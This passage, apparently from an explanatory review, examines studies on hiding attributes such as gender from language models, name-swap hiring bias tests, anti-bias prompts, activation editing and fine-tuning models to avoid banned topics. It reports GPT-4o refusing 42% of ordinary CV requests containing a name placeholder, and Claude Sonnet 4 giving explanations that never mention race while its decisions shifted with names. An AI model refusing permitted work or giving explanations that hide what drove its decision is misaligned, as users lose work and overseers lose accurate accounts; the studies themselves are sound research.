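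Their experiments on sentence pairs, tweets and synthetic data agree with the proof. INLP damaged the main task more when the concept was more strongly correlated with it, and eventually left a classifier that guessed. When they started with a classifier that didn't use the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy. Adversarial training, which Zhao and Gordon used on census records, did less of this damage, but for most datasets it left about as much of the concept in place as ordinary training did.

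### Five pairs of task and concept

A language model that answers in text has no separate profession classifier on top, and how well it names someone's gender depends on the prompt. Nag and colleagues therefore put the probe into the prompt, as a second question. They tested this on five pairs of a main task and a target concept:

| Dataset | Main task (options) | Target concept (options) | Untouched Llama-3.1-8B, main / concept |
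|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Profession (28) | Gender (2) | 90.1% / 96.3% |
| RT-Gender | Sentiment of a reply to a social media post (4) | Gender (2) | 63.4% / 75.4% |
| ToxicBias | Whether a comment is toxic (2) | Gender (2) | 77.7% / 83.4% |
| Adult Census | Whether income exceeds $50,000 (2) | Race (2) | 68.6% / 59.4% |
| SciQ with WMDP-Bio | School-type science questions (4) | Questions related to biological weapons (4) | 68.4% / 61.3% |

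The first three pairs and the fifth differ in where the answer comes from. A biography usually contains "she" or "his", so the model can get the gender from the text, and there is no stored fact about that person to forget. The fifth pair combines two unrelated questions, one from SciQ and one from WMDP-Bio (part of a benchmark for unlearning hazardous knowledge), and the model can answer the second only from what it learned in training. This is the only pair whose goal is naturally described as "unlearning".

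Adult Census is a poor test of suppression because accuracy starts close to the 50% target. The untouched model guesses race with 59.4% accuracy from records that list age, education, occupation, sex and similar attributes, and Llama-2-7B starts at 57.6%. The problem is worse for Llama-2 on SciQ with WMDP-Bio, where it starts at 23.1% and 19.7% on four-option questions, no better than the 25% expected from random guessing.

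### Flipped labels in the prompt

The prompting method in this comparison is in-context unlearning (ICUL), which Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023) designed for a different purpose in *In-Context Unlearning*. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on customer records and Alice asks it to delete hers. Retraining without her record is expensive, and the company may not have access to the weights. ICUL puts her record at the start of the prompt with a wrong label, followed by two to six other records with correct labels and then the question. The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about Alice's record, ideally to what it would have been without her data, and the correct labels keep the wrong one from having too large an effect.

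Deletion succeeds if nobody can tell from the model's confidence whether a deleted record was ever in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained models with and without the records in question and set a detector to flag 1% of cases where the records were not in the training data. If deletion is perfect, the detector also flags only 1% of cases where the records were in the training data and then deleted. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, it flagged 2.47% before ten deletions and 1.40% after, but main-task accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. With five deletions, accuracy fell by only three points, but the detector still flagged 1.83%.

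ICUL hid the records much less well when it left their labels correct or flipped the label of some other record instead. Pawelczyk and colleagues left open whether the method could work for open-ended text, and they point out that every prompt contains the data to be deleted, which an attacker might extract. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that getting a model to give incorrect outputs isn't forgetting.

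Nag and colleagues adapted ICUL to hide gender by flipping the gender labels in the exemplars. This is much harder for the model than the original task, because the biography in question no longer appears in the prompt with a wrong label. The model has to infer from a few other people's mislabelled biographies that it should mislabel this one too.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that whether models make that inference depends on their size and training. The researchers gave models 16 exemplars per label for tasks such as sentiment analysis and flipped a growing share of the labels. Once most labels are flipped, a model that follows the exemplars should get most answers wrong by the original labels. With every label flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of small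 models changed little, and that of the GPT-3 models fell at most to chance level.

Instruction tuning made models worse at following flipped labels. Measured against the original labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but that of its instruction-tuned version never fell below chance. Instruction tuning uses ordinary labels such as "positive", which presumably strengthens the habit of reading them in their ordinary sense. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on arbitrary symbols instead of meaningful labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training data contained none.

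The instruction-tuned result is not necessarily a problem for suppression, since the target is chance accuracy, which is 50% for a two-way choice, rather than 31%. But those results used 32 exemplars, whereas Nag and colleagues used two to five, on models with seven or eight billion weights. Flipped labels should have only a partial effect in that setting, and they did. ICUL left concept accuracy on the biographies at 73.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and 67.4% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The latter is instruction-tuned, judging by its name, so instruction tuning was no obvious obstacle here, though the models differ in many other ways.

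### Subtracting a skill from the weights

SKU, or selective knowledge negation unlearning, changes the weights instead. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) introduced it for harmful knowledge. Its first stage trains a copy of the model to be good at the thing the developer wants to remove. Its second stage takes the difference between the copy and the original and moves the original the opposite way, which *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) writes as

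$$\theta_u = \theta_o - \lambda \tau$$

where θ_o stands for the original weights, τ for the change that the training produced, λ for the size of the step and θ_u for the result. If the copy has learned to name people's gender, subtracting that change should make the model worse at naming it.

The copy also learns other things, such as how to read a biography and how to lay out an answer, and the subtraction removes some of that too. This may be why SKU did so badly on the biographies with Llama-3.1-8B. It lowered profession accuracy to 78.3% and MMLU from 65.0% to 31.9%, not far above the 25% of random guessing, yet concept accuracy was still 74.9%. On RT-Gender it left MMLU at 61.9%, so SKU doesn't always do this much damage. SKU is designed to separate harmful prompts from normal ones, but for gender the two kinds of prompt are the same text.

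### Training against the most revealing prompt

MPSelectTune, Nag and colleagues' method, also trains the model's weights, but with the prompts later used to test the model. Each prompt contains an instruction listing the allowed professions and genders, a few examples with both labels correct, and a new biography.

Each prompt has two, three, four or five exemplars. They are either all random, half similar to the new biography and half random, or half similar and the other half as dissimilar as possible. These combinations make twelve prompt types, and the training set contains every biography in all twelve.

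The model then trains with LoRA on a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L = \eta_T L_T + \eta_C L_C + \eta_G L_G + \eta_F L_F$$

The weights η set the balance. The task loss *L_T* is the usual cross-entropy on the profession. The general loss *L_G* is next-token prediction on the text of the examples, which should preserve the model's ordinary language skills. The format loss *L_F* rises when the model puts probability on tokens that don't fit the required "profession, gender" form. The concept loss *L_C* pushes the model away from the correct gender:

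$$L_C = 1 - \sigma(L'_C), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

Here *L'_C* is the cross-entropy on the gender label, averaged over the prompts. Gradient ascent would raise it without limit. The function σ maps it to a value of at most 1, so *L_C* can't fall below zero and a large rise in *L'_C* can't outweigh the other losses.

This first stage is called MPTune. Nag and colleagues then measure concept accuracy separately for each prompt type, pick the type that best reveals gender, and train again on that type alone. The idea comes from adversarial erasure. If even the most revealing prompt type can't elicit gender from the model, the others shouldn't be able to either.

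These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the biographies, averaged over prompt types:

| | Main-task accuracy | Concept accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 90.1% | 96.3% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuned on both labels | 99.4% | 98.7% | 63.1% |
| Fine-tuned with flipped gender labels | 97.5% | 88.8% | 58.9% |
| ICUL | 87.5% | 73.9% | 63.1% |
| SKU | 78.3% | 74.9% | 31.9% |
| MPTune | 99.4% | 59.4% | 64.2% |
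| MPSelectTune | 99.3% | 56.6% | 64.3% |

MPSelectTune clearly achieves the best combination of the two accuracies. Its profession accuracy equals that of ordinary fine-tuning, its concept accuracy is within seven points of chance, and its MMLU score barely changes. On the other pairs, it brought Llama-3.1's concept accuracy to 49.8% for RT-Gender, 58.3% for ToxicBias and 56.9% for Adult Census. It cut the WMDP-Bio score from 61.3% to 29.9% (chance is 25%), while the science score rose from 68.4% to 75.4%.

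The table's comparison of training and prompting is less fair than it looks. ICUL changes no weights, so its MMLU score should match that of whatever model it ran on. It matches the fine-tuned model's 63.1%, not the original model's 65.0%, and the same is true for Llama-3.1 on RT-Gender, ToxicBias and Adult Census. The prompts therefore apparently had to counteract fine-tuning that had just taught the model to name gender with 98.7% accuracy. Every prompt also asks for the gender outright. Nobody asked the original model for the profession while telling it to leave gender out, which is what a developer would try first.

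The comparison closest to even is between flipping labels in the prompt and flipping them in the training data. Across three models and four datasets, flipping them in the prompt gave lower concept accuracy in all twelve cases. Main-task accuracy was higher with the prompt in six cases and with training in the other six. Flipped labels alone therefore don't explain why MPSelectTune does well, and fine-tuning doesn't suppress a concept better just because it changes the weights. The training objective seems to matter more.

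Nag and colleagues also list results for older methods that work on BERT's vectors. One of these, RLACE, leaves accuracy at 61.2% on professions and 65.9% on gender. It did much better in the LEACE experiments, where it brought gender accuracy close to chance. The comparison with the older methods mostly reflects the difference between models, since BERT starts at 79.5% on professions and a fine-tuned Llama at over 99%, helped by biographies that name the job.

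### How much depends on the prompt

Results varied widely between prompt types, which the averages don't show. After MPTune, Llama-2-7B named the correct gender 49.6% of the time when the prompt had five exemplars, some similar and some dissimilar, and 72.1% of the time when it had two, one similar and one random. A developer who tested only the first prompt would have concluded that the problem was solved. The second stage lowered the highest rate to 62.7% and the average from 61.6% to 55.6%.

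It is less certain that the gain comes from choosing the most revealing prompt, because the second stage also doubles the training time, from about 4.6 to 9.1 hours. Nag and colleagues don't report a run that spent the extra hours on all twelve types, which would have separated the effect of prompt choice from that of longer training.

They did test unseen prompts, by training on six of the twelve types and testing on the other six. Concept accuracy was 58.0% for MPTune and 56.3% for MPSelectTune, against 70.5% for SKU and 76.5% for ICUL. So the effect carries over to new numbers and selections of exemplars. But all twelve types use the same instruction, question and answer format. A user might instead ask whether to address a letter to Mr or Ms Lee, or ask for a one-sentence summary, which would probably need a pronoun. Searching through twelve prompt types therefore gives us no more reason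 to dismiss Wolf and colleagues' theorem about the worst possible prompt.

An ablation, in which they removed one loss at a time, shows what each part does for Llama-2:

| | Main-task accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four losses | 99.8% | 55.6% |
| Without the task loss | 89.5% | 63.4% |
| Without the format loss | 96.1% | 71.8% |
| Without the concept loss | 99.1% | 98.8% |

Without the concept loss, the model names the gender almost every time, so the other losses do nothing to hide it. Profession accuracy returns to 89.5%, the same as the unmodified model's, when the task loss is removed.

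Without the format loss, the model often wrote something other than "Male" or "Female" in the second position, yet measured concept accuracy went up. Nag and colleagues explain that of the two allowed words, the correct one had the higher probability. Someone reading the replies would have seen no gender in them, but could have recovered it 71.8% of the time from the token probabilities. Many programming interfaces for language models have offered these probabilities, so keeping an attribute out of the text does not always hide it from the user.

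### When a wrong answer gives away the right one

Nag and colleagues conclude that their method removes the concept from the model. The concept loss doesn't aim at that. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct gender of one person, then *L'_C* is −log *p*, and the concept loss simplifies to

$$L_C = \frac{p}{1 + p}$$

A model that guesses gives the correct gender a probability of *p* = 0.5, so *L'_C* is 0.69 and the concept loss is 0.33. If the model is confidently wrong, with *p* = 0.05, *L'_C* is 3 and the concept loss is 0.05. The concept loss keeps falling as *p* drops below chance, and it reaches its minimum when *p* is 0.

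When a question has only two options and the model reliably picks the wrong one, a user can find the right answer by choosing the other. With four options, as in WMDP-Bio, the user learns much less from a reliably wrong answer, because three options remain.

The sample answers Nag and colleagues print suggest they didn't see this as a problem. All five answers they present as successes give the wrong gender. For example, the model labels a painter "Male" when the biography says "her", and a pastor "Female" when the biography says "His". Nag and colleagues count "Dentist, Male" as a failure to unlearn because the biography says "He". A model that could no longer tell gender from a biography would get about half of these right. A recruiter also wouldn't want a system that confidently records false information about applicants.

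The measured averages fall below chance by a fraction of a point at most, so the trained models aren't reliably wrong overall. Their errors could still follow a pattern, because the concept loss acts on the average of *L'_C*, which a few extreme errors can raise a lot. Suppose a model gives the correct gender a probability of 0.99 for every nurse and 0.0001 for every surgeon, with equal numbers of both. Its concept accuracy is exactly 50% and its concept loss is 0.01, far better than the 0.33 for honest guessing, but a user who knew the pattern could work out everyone's gender. There is no evidence that this happened. Breaking down concept accuracy by profession would reveal such a pattern, as would training a small classifier to predict the true gender from the model's complete answer.

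A loss with its lowest point at chance would avoid the problem. One candidate is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - p)$$

which is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and rises in both directions, to 1.52 at *p* = 0.05. It would have to apply to each person separately, so that errors on some people couldn't make up for correct answers on others.

The order of the two questions allows another shortcut. In every prompt the main task comes first and the concept second, so a model can lower its loss by learning to get the second answer wrong, whatever the question is about. This matters most for WMDP-Bio, where a drop from 61.3% to 29.9% might mean that the model lost access to some knowledge about pathogens, or that it learned to answer the second question badly. The stable MMLU score can't distinguish these explanations, because MMLU asks one question at a time. Swapping the two questions, or asking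 the weapons question alone, would be an easy check, but Nag and colleagues report neither.

Their own figures show Llama-2's MMLU score on this pair falling from 43.9% to 24.3%, about what guessing would give, although they also write that scores remain stable for all models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the score about as much, to 24.6%, so the concept loss probably didn't cause the drop. Llama-2 was already guessing on the science and weapons questions before any training, and afterward it seems to have been guessing on everything else too.

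### Does the model still use gender?

So far these numbers concern whether a model reveals gender. To find out whether it uses gender, Nag and colleagues adapted the spuriousness score of Kumar and colleagues. It looks only at people who go against the usual pattern, such as male nurses and female surgeons, because a model that relies on gender to guess the profession will do worse on them. The score is

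$$\left| 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_f}{\text{Acc}_c} \right|$$

where Acc_f is the model's main-task accuracy on this minority group, and Acc_c is the accuracy of a "clean" classifier that doesn't rely on the concept. Kumar and colleagues proposed it as a practical check on the output of erasure methods. Nag and colleagues get their clean classifiers by using exemplars of only one gender in the prompt, once all male and once all female, and report the larger of the two scores.

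On the biographies, Llama-2 scores 0.132 untuned, 0.019 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.011 after MPSelectTune, so most of the improvement comes from learning the task. The clean accuracy is about 99.8% for every model, even the untuned one, which gets only 89.5% of all professions right, so being worse at the task in general also worsens a model's score. Comparing each model's accuracy on the minority group with its accuracy on everyone is more informative. Accuracy on the minority group is 2.8 points lower for the untuned model, 2.0 for the fine-tuned one and 1.1 for MPSelectTune.

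The fine-tuned model names people's gender correctly 99.96% of the time, yet it hardly seems to rely on gender when it picks a profession. Revealing an attribute is different from using it, and the difference is easy to see in these biographies because they name the job. Biographies without the job title would be harder to classify and would give a model more reason to rely on gender, so the score might be quite different.

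The formula also takes an absolute value, so it penalizes a model for being more accurate than the clean classifiers as well as for being less accurate. Nag and colleagues report that MPSelectTune reduces the spuriousness score by 23% to 74% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest reduction is for Llama-2 on RT-Gender, from 0.043 to 0.011. But on the minority group in that test, the ordinary fine-tuned model was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% and 67.6% for the clean classifiers. Its score was worse because it was more accurate than they were, and MPSelectTune got a better score by being less accurate, at 68.4%.

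These results all come from models with seven or eight billion weights, released in 2023 and 2024, that picked labels from a list. The results of Wei and colleagues suggest that flipped labels in the prompt would work better on larger models, perhaps so well that the answers become reliably wrong. None of the five pairs has the model write free text, where it can reveal gender through a pronoun, and where a model trained to write "Male" for a woman might also call her "he" in a letter of recommendation.

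## Experiments that tell a model to ignore an attribute when it decides

To test whether an attribute such as an applicant's gender changes a model's decision, researchers can send the model the same case twice, changing only the name, gender or race, and compare the decisions. This test is more direct than measuring concept accuracy, which can't show such an effect.

### One CV under two names

Economists first used this test on human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which they answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with made-up CVs. Names typical of White Americans got 50% more callbacks than names typical of Black Americans. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the test on 14 language models, using about 6,000 real job adverts and pairs of candidates who differed only in name. The model answered "yes" or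 "no" to each candidate separately. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a "yes", *c* the number in which only the Black-named one did, and *N* the number of all pairs, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{N}$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953, *c* was 443 and *N* was 24,024, which gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White-named candidates. The profiles in each pair were identical except for the name, and the models ran on a setting that makes their answers repeatable, so only the name could have caused the difference.

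A model can have a small gap even if names affect its answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 3.0 points in favour of Black-named candidates. Some of the differences may be due to the particular name rather than the race it suggests. For a developer who wants the model to ignore names altogether, the 15% is still more relevant than the gap.

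### Anti-bias prompts on short cases

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether instructions could stop Anthropic's Claude 2.0 from using a person's age, gender or race in its decisions. They had a language model write 70 paragraph-long cases, from job offers and mortgages to visas and organ transplants, in which "yes" was always the better outcome for the person concerned. They then filled in each case with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which produced 9,450 questions.

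They measured differences in the log odds of a "yes" instead of its probability *p*:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its log odds of a "yes" and those of a 60-year-old white man, so zero means equal treatment. With a score of 1, a 50% chance of "yes" becomes 73%, but a 95% chance becomes only 98%. Comparing probabilities directly would therefore make discrimination look small wherever nearly everyone gets a "yes".

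Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and disadvantaged people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when the case indicated a person's race only through their name.

Tamkin and colleagues then added sentences to the end of each question. In some versions, they wrote that it was important for demographics not to influence the decision, with up to four "really"s before "important". They also tried warning the model that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences. In another version, they claimed that the profile included protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if it didn't include them. In other runs, they had the model think aloud about avoiding bias before it answered.

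The legal warning and the imagined removal worked especially well, each lowering the discrimination score, averaged over seven attributes, to about 0.15. A score that size would still raise a 50% chance of "yes" to almost 54%. Scores varied about as much between writing styles, such as a formal list or an emotional plea, as between instructions.

These cases have no correct answers, so accuracy on the main task can't be measured. Tamkin and colleagues instead checked how closely the new decisions followed the original ones, and found a correlation of about 0.92 for both instructions. This rules out the possibility that the model gave everyone the same answer. It doesn't rule out a general shift, because lowering every value by the same amount would leave the correlation at 1. A correlation of 1 isn't quite the ideal either, since the original decisions included the discrimination.

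### The same instructions with a real company's details

Tamkin and colleagues said that longer documents, such as CVs, might change their results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this with 111 real CVs from information technology, varying the name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to three paragraphs on fair hiring. One of the four repeated Tamkin and colleagues' legal warning almost word for word.

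These instructions worked in the simple setting. For the realistic setting, Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, text about the company's culture from its public careers page, and in some cases the job's location. In some runs they also told the model to accept only about the top 10% of applicants. The table shows how much more often the models accepted Black-named than White-named candidates, in percentage points averaged over the four instructions. Its realistic-setting results use Meta's careers page, and the last two columns are for a method that edits the model's internal activations.

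| Model | Simple | With Meta's details | With details and editing | Change in MMLU from editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | not possible | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not possible | |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | not possible | |

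All seven models, released in 2024 and 2025, favoured Black-named candidates once the prompt included Meta's details. They also tended to favour women over men, though usually by a smaller margin. The legal warning that had worked well on Claude 2.0 left a race gap of 7.1 points on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and 10.8 points on Gemini. No instruction worked best on every model. On Mistral, the legal warning left a gap of 4.1 points, compared with 13 to 15 for the other three instructions, but on Gemini two of the others left much smaller gaps than the warning did.

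Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer mostly removed the race gap, although GPT-4o still had a gap of almost 4 points. The gap returned when the prompt also required the top 10%.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its written explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model found "Tamika Williams" worth interviewing despite her military background, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because of that background.

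### Why the simple and realistic tests disagree

In one example, Mistral's prompt included the shortest instruction, a reminder that discriminating by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. Each CV appeared under a male and a female name for each race, giving 222 applications per race.

| Setting | White-named accepted | Black-named accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 200 (90.1%) | 200 (90.1%) | 0 |
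| With Meta's details | 66 (29.7%) | 98 (44.1%) | 14.4 |
| With details and editing | 67 (30.2%) | 60 (27.0%) | −3.2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the acceptance rate. If a model accepts 90% of applicants, few decisions are close enough for a name to change them. Meta's details cut the acceptance rate by more than half, so many more decisions were close.

Log odds give a rough estimate of how much the high acceptance rate explains. The gap between 29.7% and 44.1% is 0.62 in log odds. Adding 0.62 to the log odds of a 90.1% acceptance rate gives 94.4%, so an equally strong preference would have produced a gap of about 4 points in the simple setting. The high acceptance rate could account for about 10 of the 14 points, but the simple test found no gap, which leaves about 4 points unexplained.

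GPT-4o is a clearer case because its acceptance rates were never near 100%. With the legal warning, it accepted 68.9% of White-named candidates and 69.4% of Black-named candidates in the simple setting. With Meta's details added, it accepted 57.5% and 64.6%. The gap in log odds rose from 0.02 to 0.30, so the details must have done more than make the model stricter. They either made the name matter more or made the instruction less effective. Karvonen and Marks can't tell which, because they report no run without an anti-bias instruction.

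The praise of diversity on Meta's careers page does not seem to explain the gaps. Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages and found gaps of similar size, and the details of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) suggests a more general explanation, which is that alignment training, the fine-tuning meant to make a model's behaviour acceptable, optimises behaviour for particular kinds of prompt and may not carry over when the framing changes. A CV next to a warning about discrimination looks much more like a published bias test than a page of corporate values does. I expect this is part of the answer, but nobody has compared these prompts with the models' training data.

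### Editing the model or removing the name

The editing method in the tables works on activations, the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. Karvonen and Marks ran Tamkin and colleagues' synthetic cases through each open model and averaged the activations separately for White and Black people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* of length one. Let *b* be the position along *u* halfway between the averages. The edit then replaces every activation *v* with

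$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u$$

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along that direction. Every token ends up at the halfway point, and everything at right angles to *u* stays the same. They did this for gender as well as race.

Editing with directions from short synthetic cases also worked on real CVs. The average race gaps fell below one point, but individual combinations of model and instruction still had gaps of up to 5.4 points, the largest being for gender. The edit also worked when the race signal came from a college. On anonymised CVs, Mistral favoured members of alumni groups from two historically Black colleges over those from Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. After editing, it favoured the Georgetown and Emory members by 1 point. A college can signal more than race, but the edit used only directions for race and gender.

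Editing the models lowered their general ability, as measured by MMLU, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%, a side effect that MMLU doesn't measure. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such changes, can't fully explain this increase. Before the edit, the model accepted 48% of White-named and 59% of Black-named candidates, and afterwards it accepted 67% of both. Closing the gap alone would have left the rate between 48% and 59%.

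Developers without access to the weights can't edit activations, but they can remove a candidate's name before the model sees the CV. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared removing names with giving an instruction on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the models to score 60 CVs from 1 to 10. The CVs were in a standard Japanese format, and each appeared under twelve male and twelve female names.

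With no instruction, female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. Telling the models to completely disregard name and gender reduced this gap by an estimated 0.023 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval includes reductions of up to 0.068 points, about two fifths of the gap, so the instruction could still have a modest benefit. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording.

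Replacing the name with a placeholder necessarily removed nearly the whole gap, because it made the male and female versions identical. Real CVs contain other clues to gender, such as colleges, so anonymising them may reduce the gap less. The placeholder can also disrupt the main task, as GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained it.

Some newer models may need less correction. Gao and colleagues used no anti-bias instruction, yet none of the 13 models they tested from 2024 or later had a race gap above about 3 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. But their prompts contained only a short profile and the advert's firm, title, location and date. Karvonen and Marks found gaps with much longer company descriptions, so the result for GPT-5.4-mini might not hold for prompts like those.

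### Does training remove stereotypes or move them?

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, argue that alignment training teaches models to avoid stereotypes on questions that look like bias tests, but leaves the same stereotypes in place elsewhere. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts in seven formats. In explicit prompts, the model decides, for example, which of two people from different castes should get a role. In implicit ones, it completes a sentence or chooses which group fits "pure and sacred". The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model picks the stereotypical option, and 0.5 means no preference.

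Results depend on the task format. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when it judged which of two sentences was more plausible and 0.99 when it filled in blanks. When filling in blanks about caste, models refused 8.7% of prompts with negative descriptions and 1.0% of those with positive ones, so they declined to link a low caste with pollution more often than to link a high caste with purity.

The claim that stereotypes move from explicit to implicit tasks has much weaker support. Four of the seven models had a higher average score on the explicit tasks, and the difference was large for GPT-5.4-mini (0.85 against 0.47). A model that gives the stereotype in response to some of the implicit prompts is also following instructions, such as to assign roles "based on common societal perceptions". Kumar, Gupta and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't show what alignment training changed.

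*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training. It concludes that the training increased implicit racial bias by making the model less aware of race. If this also holds for hiring decisions, an instruction to ignore race could fail because the model doesn't detect that race is involved, in which case stronger wording would not help.

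## Experiments that tell or train a model not to mention a topic

A support assistant writes whole paragraphs, unlike a hiring model that can answer "yes" or "no", and a single sentence can break a ban on a topic. If each sentence had a 1% chance of mentioning the lawsuit, an assistant that wrote 30 sentences in a conversation would mention it 26% of the time. A ban in the prompt also has to name the topic, which puts the forbidden word in the model's input just before it writes.

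### The pink elephant task

People who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, which psychologists call ironic rebound. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for a similar problem in language models. The system prompt names one thing the chatbot must not bring up (the pink elephant) and a similar thing it should discuss instead (the grey elephant). In the paper's example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities must not bring up American ones, because it has no up-to-date information about them.

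Castricato and colleagues used fine-tuning to make prompting work better. They wanted to train a model to obey "don't talk about X" for whatever X the prompt names. A developer could instead fine-tune a model never to mention one topic, such as American universities, but every new topic would then need its own training data and its own model.

For this, the researchers needed conversations that lead naturally to the forbidden topic. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, list 200 everyday subjects, and they filtered the list by hand. GPT-4 then produced about 2,500 pairs of rivals, such as Nike and Adidas. An open model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned conversations that start with one rival (the grey elephant) and drift towards the forbidden one (the pink elephant). It then wrote them out, ending each with a reply in which the chatbot mentions the pink elephant. Without the planning step,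 the conversations were not fluent or realistic enough.

StableBeluga2 next critiqued each final reply and revised it to drop the pink elephant and return to the grey one. The prompt for this step omitted the plan, because the model tended to leave the pink elephant in when the plan was included. Filters then removed conversations in which the pink elephant came up too early, was missing from the original final reply, or remained in the revision.

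The dataset has 162,000 conversations. Producing it took about 2,000 GPU hours, and prototyping took another 20,000 to 30,000. This is much more work than writing a sentence in a system prompt, although a developer who reuses the trained model doesn't have to repeat it for each topic.

### How a revision becomes a preference pair

Preference training can use the two replies to each conversation directly, with the revision as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one. Castricato and colleagues call this Direct Principle Feedback. It simplifies Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a model also critiques and revises replies, by skipping the step where people or a model rank a fresh set of replies before preference training. A revision differs from its original mainly in whether it mentions the topic, while two fresh replies may also differ in length, tone and accuracy.

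The training itself uses direct preference optimization (DPO). Let *y_w* be the revision, *y_l* the original reply, and *p_ref* a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the function from the concept loss of MPSelectTune, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here *x* is the conversation so far, including the system prompt with the ban. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the revision and halves that of the original. The bracket is then log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41.

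The number β determines how quickly a pair's influence on the weights fades during training. When the bracketed term reaches 10, that influence has fallen to about 1% of its initial strength if β is 0.5, but only to 54% if β is 0.1. Castricato and colleagues chose 0.5, a relatively large value, because they wanted a model that otherwise behaved as before.

DPO's push fades, unlike that of gradient ascent, but DPO only rewards making the revision more likely relative to the original. The loss still falls if the revision's probability halves while the original's drops to an eighth of its earlier value. The lost probability then goes to replies outside the pair, some of which could mention the pink elephant in other words. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model avoids the topic when it writes freely.

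### What training added to the ban

Castricato and colleagues trained the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of OpenHermes, an instruction-tuned model based on Llama 2. The test used only pairs of rivals that had not occurred in training. Each model wrote a new final reply to every test conversation, with and without a ban in the system prompt, and GPT-4 judged whether the reply mentioned the pink elephant directly or indirectly. On a sample of 200 replies, GPT-4's verdicts matched one human annotator's 98.5% of the time and another's 94.5% of the time.

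| Model | Mentions without a ban | Mentions with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained on the pairs | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained on the pairs | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The ban did not meaningfully reduce how often the original OpenHermes models mentioned the forbidden topic, and the smaller model mentioned it slightly more often. After training, the ban cut mentions by half or more. Without a ban, the trained models mentioned the topic as often as before, so they had learned to follow a restriction rather than to avoid particular subjects.

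Training had little effect on general ability. The average on four standard tests, including MMLU, rose by 0.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, the smaller model gained 0.09 and the larger one lost 0.19. Most of the benefit came from the first pass through the data, and two more passes raised the smaller model's success rate only from 80.2% to 82.8%.

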